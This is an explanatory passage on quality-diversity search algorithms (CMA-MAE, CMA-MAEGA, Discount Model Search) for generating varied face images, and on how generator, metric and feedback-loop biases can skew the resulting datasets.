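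### CMA-MAE and its acceptance threshold

CMA-ES, an older optimiser, learns which directions are useful to search. It draws a batch of vectors from a normal distribution around a search point and ranks them by the objective. It then moves the search point towards the best vectors and reshapes the distribution to favour their directions. CMA-ME adds an archive and ranks vectors by how much they improve it. For an occupied cell, the improvement is the new image's score minus the stored image's score.

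This ranking makes the search leave good regions too early. Suppose the best possible image for a cell would score 100, and the search has found one that scores 90. Finding the best image would count as an improvement of only 10, so the search moves on to cells where even a poor image would count as a larger improvement.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, introduced CMA-MAE to solve this problem. Their algorithm gives each cell an acceptance threshold t, which starts at a minimum value such as 0. The improvement from a new image is

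Δ = f(θ) − t

and if it is positive, the threshold changes to

t ← (1 − α)t + αf(θ)

where α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the threshold rises. With t = 0 and α = 0.1, a score of 90 raises the threshold to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 90 = 9. A later score of 100 then counts as an improvement of 91, where the older rule would give 10. The search therefore keeps working on this part of the archive.

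The reward for staying in one cell shrinks gradually. If images that score 100 keep landing in the same cell and α is 0.5, they count as improvements of 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. Under the older rule, the first would count as 100 and the rest as 0. When every image has the same score, an image's improvement depends only on how many images have already landed in its cell. Fontaine and Nikolaidis proved that CMA-MAE then moves towards the cells it has visited least.

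The value of α sets the balance between quality and variety. At α = 0 the thresholds never rise and CMA-MAE behaves like CMA-ES, which ignores variety. At α = 1 it behaves like CMA-ME. On one mathematical test problem, coverage was 6% at α = 0, 76% to 83% for α between 0.001 and 0.1, and 44% at α = 1.

The right value also depends on the size of the cells. If each cell is split into four, every new cell gets about a quarter of the visits, so its threshold has to rise faster per visit. For an archive with r times as many cells, Fontaine and Nikolaidis derive

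α₂ = 1 − (1 − α₁)^r

With four times as many cells, 0.01 becomes 0.0394.

With a low threshold, a worse image can replace a better one. In the example above, an image that scores 50 would beat the threshold of 9 and replace the image that scored 90. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore keep a separate record of the best image found for each cell.

CMA-MAE's advantage was smaller on faces than on mathematical test problems. In the search for images of Beyoncé with the first version of StyleGAN, CMA-MAE filled 25.1% of the cells, compared with 19.6% for CMA-ME and 19.4% for MAP-Elites.

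### Following gradients

CMA-MAE becomes impractical in very large latent spaces because it has to store a covariance matrix, a table that describes how the numbers in a vector should vary together. For a vector of 9,216 numbers, this table has about 85 million entries.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis also developed a gradient version, CMA-MAEGA, that avoids the large table. StyleGAN and CLIP are both neural networks, so a computer can calculate how a small change to each latent number would affect the objective and each measure. The results form gradients, which are directions in the latent space. ∇f points towards better images, and the gradient of a skin-tone measure points towards higher values on that scale. In the form that Chang and colleagues use, the algorithm creates new vectors by combining these directions:

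θ′ = θ + |c₀|∇f(θ) + c₁∇m₁(θ) + … + c_k∇m_k(θ)

The coefficients c₀ to c_k are random numbers that set how far to move in each direction. Suppose the measures are skin tone and age, and the coefficients are 0.5, 2 and −1. With gradients scaled to length 1, the new vector moves half a unit towards higher quality, two units towards darker skin and one unit towards a younger face. The formula uses the absolute value of c₀ so that the quality term never moves the vector against the quality gradient.

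The algorithm generates an image for each new vector and ranks the steps by how much each image improves on its cell's threshold. It then moves θ in the directions of the highest-ranked steps and adjusts the coefficient distribution to match. If a round changes nothing in the archive, the search restarts from a randomly chosen stored image. With four measures, the algorithm only has to learn a distribution over five coefficients instead of 9,216 latent numbers.

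Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested this method on StyleGAN2 by searching for pictures of Tom Cruise with different ages and hair lengths. CMA-MAEGA filled 18.6% of the cells, and a gradient method with the older improvement rule filled 14.9%. MAP-Elites filled 4.5%, and its variant filled 8.8%. Both drifted out of the region of the latent space that StyleGAN2 had learned to turn into faces.

Gradients do not always help. On the first StyleGAN, the gradient version filled 23.8% of the cells, slightly fewer than CMA-MAE did without gradients. Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute this to that model's latent space, which they describe as ill-conditioned, meaning that steps of the same size have very different effects depending on their direction.

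A measure based on a single prompt makes it easier for a search to exploit CLIP's errors. To cover the whole scale for "A small child", the search must also find images that fit the prompt badly, and a distorted face fits it as badly as an old one. For the Tom Cruise search, Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore subtracted the score for an elderly person from the score for a child. They also averaged CLIP's scores over 32 random cut-outs of each image, which makes the gradients less noisy.

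### The method of Chang and colleagues

Chang and colleagues used CMA-MAEGA to build a dataset for training face recognition models. Their measures are the CLIP scales described earlier, each based on two opposite prompts.

| Measure | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Gender presentation | "A feminine person" | "A masculine person" |
| Skin tone | "A person with light skin" | "A person with dark skin" |
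| Hair length | "A person with short hair" | "A person with long hair" |
| Age | "A person in their 20s" | "A person in their 50s" |

The objective has three parts:

f(θ) = g_text − 0.5 g_similar − 0.2 g_region

The first part, g_text, is the CLIP quality score, which uses positive and negative prompts. The second, g_similar, discourages near copies by measuring CLIP similarity to images from the last 100 rounds. The four measures alone do not prevent near copies, because neighbouring cells could hold the same face with slightly longer hair.

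The third part keeps the search in the usual region of the latent space:

g_region = [max(d, 0.5D) − 0.5D]²

Here d measures how far the vector lies from the usual latent vectors, and D is the average of this distance for 10,000 random vectors. A vector at 0.4D has no penalty, one at D has a penalty of 0.25D², and one at 1.5D has a penalty of D². Even a typical random vector is therefore penalised, which pulls the search towards the average face. Truncation has much the same effect, and it removed Black faces from the output of an FFHQ model. The skin-tone measure counteracts the penalty's pull, because filling the cells at the dark end of the scale also counts as an improvement.

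Each run lasted 6,000 rounds and generated 198,000 images, with one image at the search point and 32 around it in every round. A single run produced a dataset of 15,000 faces in about four hours. For a dataset of 50,000, Chang and colleagues combined three runs that each started with an empty archive. This took 17.5 hours without parallel computing, and about one in twelve of the generated images ended up in the dataset. Separate runs add variety because they can find different faces for the same cell.

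The search finds single faces, but a face recognition model needs several pictures of each person. Chang and colleagues divided the faces into nine blocks by gender presentation and skin tone. Within each block, they grouped similar latent vectors into clusters averaging two vectors each and gave every cluster one identity label. These labels are approximate because two similar faces are not necessarily the same person.

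They then changed each vector to vary head rotation and facial expression, which gave nine versions of every face. Some edits had side effects, such as making one person look younger, giving another denser facial hair, and brightening a third picture. Chang and colleagues warn that if such edits change the identity of dark-skinned people more often, the resulting classifier could become more biased against them. They recommend checking the edits separately for each group.

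### Discount Model Search

The number of cells grows quickly with each added measure. With ten ranges per measure, four measures give 10,000 cells, but ten measures give 10 billion. An algorithm can limit the number by placing, say, 10,000 centre points in the space and assigning each image to the nearest one, but each cell then covers a much larger region.

Large cells are a problem when most latent vectors produce similar measures, a condition Tjanaka and colleagues call distortion. In their standard test, each vector has 100 numbers, and each measure is the sum of part of the vector. Random sums cluster around the middle, just as the total of ten dice is usually close to 35. In the version with ten measures, CMA-MAE created 540 vectors per round, but eventually they fell into only about 30 cells.

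Every vector in a cell has the same threshold, so vectors with equal scores count as equal improvements, even if one lies in the middle of the cell and another lies right beside an unexplored cell. The ranking then doesn't show which direction to search, and the search stalls.

Discount Model Search replaces the table of thresholds with a neural network that takes an image's measures as input and outputs a threshold. Because the output changes smoothly, an image whose measures are closer to an unexplored region gets a lower threshold and counts as a larger improvement. The archive still has cells, but the algorithm uses them only to store the best images and identify empty regions.

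Before the search begins, the network learns to output the minimum score at the centres of 1,000 cells. In each round, the algorithm ranks new vectors by their score minus the network's output and updates its search distribution as CMA-MAE does. It then applies CMA-MAE's threshold formula to each new vector and trains the network on the results. The training data also include the centres of up to 100 empty cells, with the minimum score as the target. When Tjanaka and colleagues left these out, the network produced high values for regions where it had no data, so those regions looked fully explored and performance dropped.

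On the test problem with two measures, the new method reached 95.9% coverage, compared with 81.0% for CMA-MAE. With ten measures, it reached 89.2%, compared with 7.0% for CMA-MAE. The method therefore helped most when the cells were large and most vectors fell into a few of them.

After the network raises the threshold at one point, the search can also move a tiny distance to a point where the threshold is still low and get credit for the same improvement again. A space with many measures has many such points. Tjanaka and colleagues suspect that this is why regular restarts helped so much. On a ten-measure problem in which all scores were equal, restarting every 100 rounds raised coverage from 21% to 80%.

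### Example photographs as cells

Discount Model Search can use entire images as measures. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, far too many for a grid, and most combinations of those numbers look like noise. A dataset of measures marks the small part of this space that interests the user. Each example image is the centre of one cell, and each generated image goes in the cell whose centre it most resembles.

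This spares the user from describing an idea such as "where the hiker is" with a few numerical scales. Other methods get their scales by having a language model rate each result or by learning them from human preferences. The search then tries to cover those scales, whereas example images give it exact points to reach. Tjanaka and colleagues acknowledge that scales may be more practical when no suitable dataset exists, because putting one together takes a lot of work.

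In the first test of the idea, the search arranged 30 triangles into simple pictures resembling 1,000 example images. With handwritten digits as examples, Discount Model Search filled 99.8% of the cells and CMA-MAE filled 99.5%, which was not a significant difference. With pictures of clothing, Discount Model Search filled 72.3% and CMA-MAE filled 63.9%.

The hiker experiment was much harder. The generator was a version of StyleGAN3 trained on FFHQ faces, and the 10,000 LHQ landscapes defined the cells. Comparing a face with a landscape pixel by pixel would be meaningless, so Tjanaka and colleagues used CLIP similarity as the distance. Someone in a thick jacket should then be matched with snowy mountains, and someone in light clothes with a beach. The objective was

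f = (fit to prompt + fit to landscape) / 2 − penalty

The prompt was "A photo of the face of a hiker". The penalty applied to vectors far outside StyleGAN3's usual region. CLIP supplied the two fit scores and the distances, and the threshold network took CLIP's image vectors as input. An error in CLIP could therefore affect every part of the search.

Each run generated 360,000 images. The table gives averages over five runs.

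| Method | Coverage | Cells filled | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites, line variant | 7.49% | 749 | about −51,800 |
| MAP-Elites | 5.06% | 506 | large negative value |
| Discount Model Search | 3.77% | 377 | 214.9 |
| CMA-MAE | 1.56% | 156 | 14.6 |

The MAP-Elites methods filled the most cells, but only by using vectors far outside the region where StyleGAN3 produces normal faces, which explains their negative scores. Coverage includes every filled cell, however bad its image, so it can be misleading without the QD score.

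Discount Model Search filled 2.4 times as many cells as CMA-MAE, a statistically significant difference. The neural network may not be the only reason, because Tjanaka and colleagues set α to 1.0 for Discount Model Search and to 0.01 for CMA-MAE, and a higher α favours exploration. They tuned the older methods, so 0.01 may have suited CMA-MAE best, but they report no hiker results with the same α for both.

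Even the better of these two methods left more than 9,600 landscapes without a hiker. StyleGAN3 was trained on portraits that show little clothing, so it may be unable to produce suitable hikers for many landscapes. Another probable cause is that each hiker can fill only the cell of the closest matching landscape, even if the same hiker would suit 50 similar photographs of snowy mountains.

A run took about 79 minutes, so the experiment is far from producing a training dataset. Chang and colleagues obtained 15,000 faces in about four hours, but they used different hardware and had to cover only four scales.

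## How the biases combine during a search

Tjanaka and colleagues' warning about worsened biases remains untested. They report how many landscapes received a hiker and how well the images scored, but not the hikers' skin tone, age or gender.

The warning rests on four premises. The generator produces images of some groups rarely or poorly. The metric scores images of some groups less accurately than others. The example images include some kinds of variety and leave out others. Finally, the search chooses images using all three, so their errors can reinforce one another.

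### The premises

StyleGAN2 largely copies the makeup of FFHQ, so it rarely produces some groups, and the images it does produce of them may score worse. In *Sampling Strategies for Mitigating Bias in Face Synthesis Methods*, Maragkoudakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024) generated 5,000 StyleGAN2 faces and ranked them with GIQA, an automatic quality score for generated images. Most of the top 50 were white men, and most of the bottom 50 were children of colour. Keeping only the best-scoring images would therefore make the dataset less balanced than the generator's random output. The ranking cannot show whether StyleGAN2 draws these children worse or GIQA underrates them, but a search that relies on the score would discard their images either way.

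*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that scoring models trained on human preferences tend to score attractive faces higher, whatever the caption. The effects of the generator and the metric are again hard to separate because, as the paper acknowledges, imbalanced training data may have made some of its edited test images better than others.

What the example images leave out can also bias the search. In the hiker search, fitting the landscapes required different clothing but not different people, so all 377 hikers could have had light skin without any loss of coverage. Because the objective rewards fit to the landscape, CLIP's association of African and Asian ancestry with rural scenes could also affect which hiker a cell keeps. The filled cells may also represent the examples poorly. Tjanaka and colleagues suggest that hikers dressed for warm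 weather may be easy to find and those dressed for the cold hard to find. In that case, a dataset made from the 377 filled cells would contain too few winter scenes, however many the landscape photographs included.

An invented example shows how these errors can reinforce one another. Suppose ten faces land in a cell for dark skin, and the search keeps the highest-scoring face. Eight show dark-skinned people, and two show light-skinned people in dim light whom CLIP has misplaced. If quality scores are distributed the same way for both groups, the search keeps a light-skinned face 20% of the time. If light-skinned faces score half a standard deviation higher on average, and scores are normally distributed, the figure rises to 36%. With a hundred candidates in the same proportions, it rises to 46%, because a small difference in averages matters more among the highest scores. A longer search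 can therefore make the dataset worse even though the generator and CLIP stay the same. The problem also grows if the generator makes fewer dark-skinned faces, because misplaced faces then make up more of the candidates.

### The closest direct test

Abdel Magid and colleagues came closest to measuring this combination when they adjusted a generator's starting noise to raise a score. Each step of their search changed the noise ε as follows:

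ε ← ε + η∇[K(ε) + λR(G(ε, p), p)]

G is the generator, p the prompt and R the scoring model. K regularises the noise, λ is the weight of the score, and η is the step size. The method resembles Chang and colleagues' objective in combining a quality score with a restriction on the generator's input.

The shift towards white faces described earlier affected more than 80% of the images of Black people under ImageReward and HPS. This is direct evidence that a generator and a metric can together make a group disappear from the images during a search.

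However, this search improved one image at a time and had no archive. A quality-diversity search with skin tone as a measure would put the new, lighter face in a different cell and keep the original. The archive therefore preserves variation in the attributes chosen as measures, provided that the measures work, but not in other attributes. This makes the result more worrying for the hiker search, which did not use skin tone as a measure, than for Chang and colleagues' search, which did.

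No published experiment appears to have tested all three sources of bias together. Researchers could run the hiker search several times, changing only the generator, the image encoder or the landscapes each time. People would then label the hikers in the filled cells and in a random sample from the same generator. Comparing the two sets of labels would show whether the search had amplified an imbalance, and comparing the runs would show which component was responsible.

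### False hits in rare groups

A search for a rare group can go wrong even if the classifier is equally accurate for everyone. Suppose a group makes up a share p of the generated faces. The classifier recognises a share r of the group's members and wrongly assigns a share e of all other faces to the group. The share of its hits that are correct is then

pr / [pr + (1 − p)e]

The table applies this formula to the 10,000 random faces that Jain and colleagues classified, using their counts as the true group sizes and assumed values of 95% for r and 1% for e.

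| Group | True members | Correct hits | False hits | Share of hits that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 26 | 25 | 100 | 20% |
| Black | 171 | 162 | 98 | 62% |
| White | 6,500 | 6,175 | 35 | over 99% |

The same classifier is almost always right when it labels a face as white and usually wrong when it labels one as Indian. The difference comes entirely from group size, because a rare group has few members to find and many other faces the classifier can mistake for them.

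These error rates are assumptions, and 1% is too high for the classifier that Jain and colleagues used. The classifier in the table would label about 125 faces as Indian, but theirs labelled only 26, so its rate of false hits for this group was at most about 0.26% in that sample. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean about ten false hits, so only about 16 of the 26 labels would be correct.

False hits matter more in a search than in random sampling, because the search uses them as starting points. At the rates in the table, four out of five searches for Indian faces would start from a face that does not look Indian.

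Jain and colleagues expect such errors to stay limited, but that depends on how similar the errors are. Suppose each accepted face adds two slightly changed copies to the queue. If the classifier accepts only 1% of the copies of a wrongly labelled face, the search from that face soon ends. But the copies may share the lighting or facial feature that misled the classifier. If it accepts 80% of them, each wrong face leads to 1.6 more on average, and after ten generations the first one will have added about 290 wrong faces to the dataset. With two copies per face, the number of errors grows whenever the classifier accepts more than half of the copies.

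Thousands of distinct, realistic faces could have the wrong race label and would still pass both the face detector and the face recognition model that Jain and colleagues used to test whether the generated people were distinct.

A quality-diversity search can spread errors in a similar way, because a misplaced face in the archive can become the starting point for new images.

### What the search did to a face dataset

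The search by Chang and colleagues used skin tone, age, gender presentation and hair length as measures. They also ran their classifiers on the 50,000 faces from this search. Comparing these faces with the random ones shows how the search changed the dataset's makeup.

| Attribute | Random faces | Faces from the search | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 69.8% | 56.8% | −13.0 |
| Mixed skin | 20.8% | 18.1% | −2.7 |
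| Dark skin | 9.4% | 25.2% | +15.8 |
| Old | 37.0% | 45.7% | +8.7 |
| Feminine | 51.8% | 44.6% | −7.2 |
| Masculine | 44.0% | 51.1% | +7.1 |
| Outdoor background | 73.8% | 73.4% | −0.4 |
| Facing the camera | 54.5% | 68.0% | +13.5 |
| In profile | 12.6% | 5.8% | −6.8 |

The search reduced bias in skin tone and age. The number of dark-skinned faces rose from about 4,700 to 12,600, but the share of faces with mixed skin tones fell, although it was already well below a third. Gender presentation hardly became more even, because a small feminine majority turned into a masculine one of almost the same size.

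Head rotation became much less balanced. It was not one of the measures, so the search did not favour keeping faces that looked to the side. The prompt for "a detailed photo" may also have favoured a clear view of the face, but Chang and colleagues did not test this. They cite the skew as an example of why nobody can list every relevant attribute in advance. Their later edits to head rotation probably made the final training images more varied than the table suggests. The share of outdoor backgrounds, which was not a measure either, hardly changed, so leaving an attribute out of the measures does not always skew it.

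Some combinations remained scarce even though both attributes were measures. Few faces scored high for both "dark skin" and "feminine", or for both "light skin" and "masculine". People in their 20s with long hair were also scarce. Chang and colleagues warn that such associations could strengthen stereotypes in models trained on the images. They do not establish whether StyleGAN2 makes few feminine, dark-skinned faces or CLIP scores such faces as too masculine.

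The search may have increased the number of feminine, dark-skinned faces and still strengthened the link between skin tone and gender. If the two attributes were independent in the random images, about 2,400 of those 50,000 faces would be both feminine and dark-skinned. The dataset from the search would have more than that as long as at least 19% of its dark-skinned faces were feminine. If the share were 30%, for example, the number would rise to about 3,800, but the dataset would also have a new spurious correlation between dark skin and masculine faces.

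### Penalties on unusual latent vectors

A penalty that keeps the search close to ordinary latent vectors could explain part of this pattern. It is meant to prevent the unrealistic images that Fontaine and Nikolaidis got when their search moved too far from the average. But what counts as ordinary depends on the generator's training data, so if most of the training faces were light-skinned, the penalty may also steer the search away from dark skin.

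Chang and colleagues' penalty is almost twice as large for a vector 20% further out than average as for an average one. If faces from a rare group tend to lie further out, they have to score better on the rest of the objective to compete. Chang and colleagues also set a minimum score for images to enter the archive, so a large enough penalty could leave a cell empty.

This is an inference, because nobody seems to have compared the penalty across groups. Truncation towards the average face did remove Black faces in Maluleke and colleagues' experiments. Chang and colleagues also describe very dark skin, very light skin and long hair as outliers in StyleGAN2's latent space, but they based this on the spread of CLIP scores rather than the distances that the penalty uses. Anyone with the generator could check this by measuring the average distance for each group in a random sample. If rare groups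 do lie further out, the penalty could start at a greater distance, and a face detector could reject distorted images.

The penalty would probably matter more in the hiker search, which had no skin-tone measure to pull in the other direction.

### The PULSE dispute

A public dispute in 2020 had already drawn attention to this kind of problem. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, used StyleGAN to turn blurred pictures of faces into sharp ones. Their method searches the latent space for a face that matches the blurred picture when shrunk to the same size. It minimises

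‖DS(G(z)) − I‖

where I is the blurred picture, G(z) is the generated face and DS shrinks it. Many different faces can match the same few pixels, so the result is a plausible face but not a recovery of the original person.

After the code became public, a user entered a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama and got back an image of a white man. Other users found similar failures. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the mostly white training photographs, while the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru objected to reducing the harms of machine learning to biased data.

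PULSE produced these results without a biased scoring model, since it only compared pixels. A light-skinned face in shadow can give much the same pixels as a dark-skinned face in brighter light. If StyleGAN generates the light-skinned face far more readily, the search is more likely to find it.

Menon and colleagues later discussed three possible causes. StyleGAN might have placed faces of people of colour in sparse parts of the latent space, where the limits on the search would exclude them. The search might have failed to find such faces within those limits. Or StyleGAN might produce too few of them. Menon and colleagues noted that most of the faces it generated at random were white.

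Their method searches only the surface of a sphere, because random vectors from a high-dimensional normal distribution nearly all lie at about the same distance from the centre. An ordinary penalty based on probability would pull the search towards the centre, away from those vectors. Changing the size of the sphere did not seem to affect the bias. This weakens the argument that distance from the centre explains missing groups, though it does not directly test Chang and colleagues' penalty, which works differently.

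*Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024) supports the training-data explanation. It trained PULSE and other methods on FairFace, which is racially balanced, and on an unbalanced version, UnfairFace. After training on UnfairFace, the methods gave Black people considerably lighter skin than in the original photographs. After training on FairFace, the results matched the originals better for all races. However, the bias differed between methods trained on the same unbalanced data, so how a method uses its data also matters. The diffusion-based methods showed less severe bias but produced blurrier faces, except for white people, whose pictures were sharper.

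A search can also change a dataset by returning no result for some images. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) ran PULSE on 30,000 celebrity photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Even with twice the usual number of steps, PULSE produced no result for 7,908 of them, or 26%. If these failures were more common for some groups, the remaining images would be less balanced than the originals, even if every successful result kept the person's race.

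### Using measures to find hidden groups

Fontaine and Nikolaidis mention PULSE's approach as a possible source of bias, but argue that a quality-diversity search could help counter it. A generator may be able to make a certain kind of face even though the layout of its latent space leads an ordinary search elsewhere. A quality-diversity search with a suitable measure is rewarded for reaching those faces, so it can target them. It may also help show whether the generator can't make faces from a particular group, or can make them but an ordinary search misses them.

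Chang and colleagues got many more dark-skinned faces from StyleGAN2 than its random output suggested it could make, which supports this argument. Jain and colleagues generated 50,000 Indian identities, which also supports it if their classifier was mostly right. They estimate that for some groups they generated almost 50 times as many distinct people as FFHQ contains.

Even a simpler method can recover some of what random sampling misses. Maragkoudakis and colleagues chose faces from under-represented groups and sampled new latent vectors near them, either on a line between two faces or in a region around one. They added the resulting images to their original 5,000. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest group divided by the size of the smallest, so it is 1 when all groups are the same size.

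| Images | Gender ratio | Age ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.63 | 21.3 |
| With samples between two faces | 1.84 | 11.4 |
| With samples around one face | 2.15 | 16.7 |

Among the images with the highest quality scores, men and women became about equally common, so filtering by quality no longer had to favour men. But large age gaps remained, and sampling between two faces produced many similar pictures. The gender figures depend heavily on the classifier or the sampling settings. A male-to-female ratio of 2.63 means about 72% of the random faces looked male, whereas Chang and colleagues classified only 44% of their random StyleGAN2 faces as masculine.

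If a search finds images of a group and people confirm that they are good, the generator can make them, but a failed search doesn't show that it can't. The measure may have guided the search in the wrong direction, as when "A small child" failed to produce convincing young faces but another prompt succeeded. A latent penalty or too short a search could also leave cells empty. A researcher can try other prompts, loosen the penalty or start from a known example before concluding that the generator can't make images of the group.

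Starting from a real photograph is not always a reliable test. Jain and colleagues tried to find latent vectors that reproduced photographs of real people, but often got unclear or "demonic" faces because the method was also fitting clothes and backgrounds. It worked less well for under-represented groups, for which they say StyleGAN2 has much less variety. The generator may therefore contain many hard-to-find faces from a group and still lack much of the variety found among real people.

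## What happens when generated images train the next model

People post generated images online, and developers collect images from the web to train new models. Images from a generator that shows too few women as engineers may therefore end up in a later generator's training data. If the later generator reduces the share of women further, a small distortion could grow with each new model.

Growing bias differs from model collapse, a general loss of variety and quality in models that train repeatedly on generated data. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) explains that statistical errors accumulate over the generations until rare cases disappear. Those cases often include rare groups, but collapse and growing bias can also occur separately. A generator could make increasingly similar faces while half of them remain women, or keep making sharp,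 varied faces with fewer women in each generation. In language models, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found that repeated training on generated text widened gaps between demographic groups while the usual measure of how well a model predicts text was still improving.

### A simple model of the loop

Suppose that a group makes up 30% of real images, that each generator shrinks the group's share by a fifth, and that half of each new training set is real. If p is the group's share of one training set, its share of the next is

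p′ = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8p = 0.15 + 0.4p

The first training set is entirely real, so the share starts at 30%. It then falls to 27%, 25.8% and 25.3%, and settles at

p = 0.15 / (1 − 0.4) = 25%

The generator's own images then show the group 20% of the time. With no real data, the share falls by a fifth in each generation, to 24%, then 19.2%, and about 3% after ten generations.

Suppose real images make up a fraction a of each training set, the group makes up a fraction r of the real images, and each generator preserves a fraction s of the group's share in its training set. The group's share of the training set then settles at ar / [1 − (1 − a)s]. The table uses r = 30% and s = 0.8.

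| Real images in each training set | Group's share of training data | Group's share of generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 8.6% |
| 25% | 18.8% | 15.0% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| 75% | 28.1% | 22.5% |

A single generator trained only on real images would already produce 24%, so with 75% real data the loop costs just another 1.5 points.

Old errors fade because real data dilute them. When half the data are real, the shortfall in the training set is 3 + 1.2 + 0.48 + …, which adds up to 5 points. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) derives a similar result. Under certain conditions, the accumulated error is a weighted sum of each generation's error, with less weight on older errors.

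The model leaves out a lot, and its loss of a fifth per generation is an assumption. The StyleGAN2 models described earlier copied group shares much more accurately. But even if the group lost only 2% of its share per generation, far too little to detect in 1,000 images, its share would fall from 30% to 24.5% after ten generations without real data. With half real data, the share would settle at 29.4%.

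The model also does not account for chance. If a group makes up 0.1% of a generator's output, a random set of 1,000 images has a 37% probability of containing no one from that group, and without real data the group may never return. The model also leaves out filtering, image quality and the possibility that several generators learn from one another. Finally, it assumes that the real data stay the same. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, point out that people may stop using a system that works badly for them and so become scarcer in later real data too.

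### Feeding back labels and captions

Labels can create a feedback loop even if the images do not change. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied classifiers whose predictions become labels for later training. Suppose that each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. If a model's predictions are never more biased than its training data by more than δ, and δ does not grow as the dataset does, the total increase in bias is at most

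(m + k)δ / m

The limit is 2δ when half the labels are human and 5δ when a fifth are. In the simple model above, the first generator loses 6 points, so the limit with half human labels would be 12. The actual loss is 10 points, because each generator loses a fifth of the share in its training data, so the loss in points gets smaller as that share shrinks.

The size of δ depends on how the model handles uncertainty. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of pictures of female health workers that don't show whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. If two thirds of them are nurses, a classifier that always picks the most likely label will label them all as nurses, while one that guesses "nurse" at random two thirds of the time will be wrong more often but will preserve the proportions. By the same logic, truncation and high guidance should be risky in a loop, since both make a generator produce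 typical images more often than they appear in its training data.

In one experiment, half of the images showed dogs and the rest were divided among nine other classes. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of images it classified as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. When the model supplied half of the new labels, the share rose by 0.3 points.

Gender labels were much less stable. Taori and Hashimoto used imSitu, a dataset of people doing everyday activities, and looked at activities for which about 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model already predicted "female" for 90% of them. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. Predictions for mostly male activities also became more male, so an overall count of men and women could have missed much of the change.

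Captions can also pass bias from one model to another. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (Dogan, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), a model described the activity or emotion in a photograph, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated a new image from the description. The descriptions rarely mentioned gender or age, so the generator had to fill them in. After one pass, the people tended to look younger, and those in the emotion images also tended to look more female. The model that wrote the descriptions also judged the age and gender of the people in the new images, so its errors may account for part of the shift.

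### Replacing photographs with generated images

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested how replacing a growing share of a dataset with generated images affects new models trained on it. They used Stable Diffusion to generate an image from each caption in COCO and CC3M, two collections of captioned images, then replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the originals. They trained OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on the resulting CC3M datasets of 2.8 million images, and two captioning models on the resulting COCO datasets.

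The researchers measured OpenCLIP's bias in three ways. The retrieval gap compares, across groups, how often the model's top five results for a caption include the right image. Self-similarity is the average cosine similarity between images of one group, and a high value means the model distinguishes the group's members poorly. Person preference is the share of a group's images that fit "a photo of a person" better than a description naming the group, such as "a photo of a white person". It indicates which groups the model treats as the default.

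| Measure | Bias grew | Bias shrank | No change or no clear trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval gap, CC3M | Age | Gender | Skin tone, ethnicity |
| Retrieval gap, COCO | | | Gender, skin tone |
| Self-similarity | | Gender, age | Ethnicity |
| Person preference | | | Gender, age, ethnicity |

To measure bias in captioning models, Chen and colleagues hid words such as "woman" and trained a classifier to guess the pictured person's gender or skin tone from the rest of the caption. The bias score is how much more the model's captions revealed than human captions did. The skin-tone score rose from 1.1 to 3.1 in one model as generated images replaced all the photographs, but began and ended at 2.2 in the other. The second model's gender score rose from 3.6 to 7.6 when 20% of the images were generated, then fell to 2.2 when all of them were, so an experiment that tested only one level of replacement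 could have found either amplification or improvement.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of consistent amplification. First, the original datasets may already have been about as biased as Stable Diffusion. In the part of CC3M used for testing, for example, 3,166 images show people with lighter skin and 318 show people with darker skin. Second, Stable Diffusion often blurred faces in pictures of several people, which may have kept the new models from learning gender or age from them. Better generators draw clearer faces, so blurring is not a reliable protection. Stereotyped images generated from culturally specific words in captions could, however, have increased ethnic bias.

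The choice of prompts probably also mattered. In Seshadri and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion hardly amplified gender bias when the prompts were its own training captions. Chen and colleagues also used existing captions, many of which presumably state the person's gender. Images that people generate from their own, vaguer prompts could be more biased. Chen and colleagues' experiment covers only one round, because Stable Diffusion never trained on the new images.

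### Retraining the generator on its own images

Wyllie and colleagues trained chains of generators, each only on images from the one before it. On CelebA, the celebrity dataset, the minority gender group's share fell to 0% within ten generations. On FairFace, which is more balanced, the images deteriorated badly but the groups kept their shares.

Experiments with coloured digits show why such outcomes are hard to predict. In one dataset, the images converged on a shape like an 8, but both colours remained common. In another, they converged on a shape like a 3, and one combination of colour and digit class grew to 60% of the images. Which groups survived therefore depended partly on the shape the generators happened to converge on.

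Retraining a model on its own images can also skew a dataset that began nearly balanced. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained a chest X-ray generator on its own images. The share of male patients rose from 53% to 70% in four generations, and ages narrowed towards middle age. In a separate comparison, the male share reached 74% whether the number of images stayed constant or grew fivefold.

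The drift does not always favour the majority or men. In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) retrained Stable Diffusion ten times on images it had made from 1,000 COCO captions. They then requested pictures of people in ten occupations without mentioning gender. The share of women generally rose, even in occupations where women were already a large majority.

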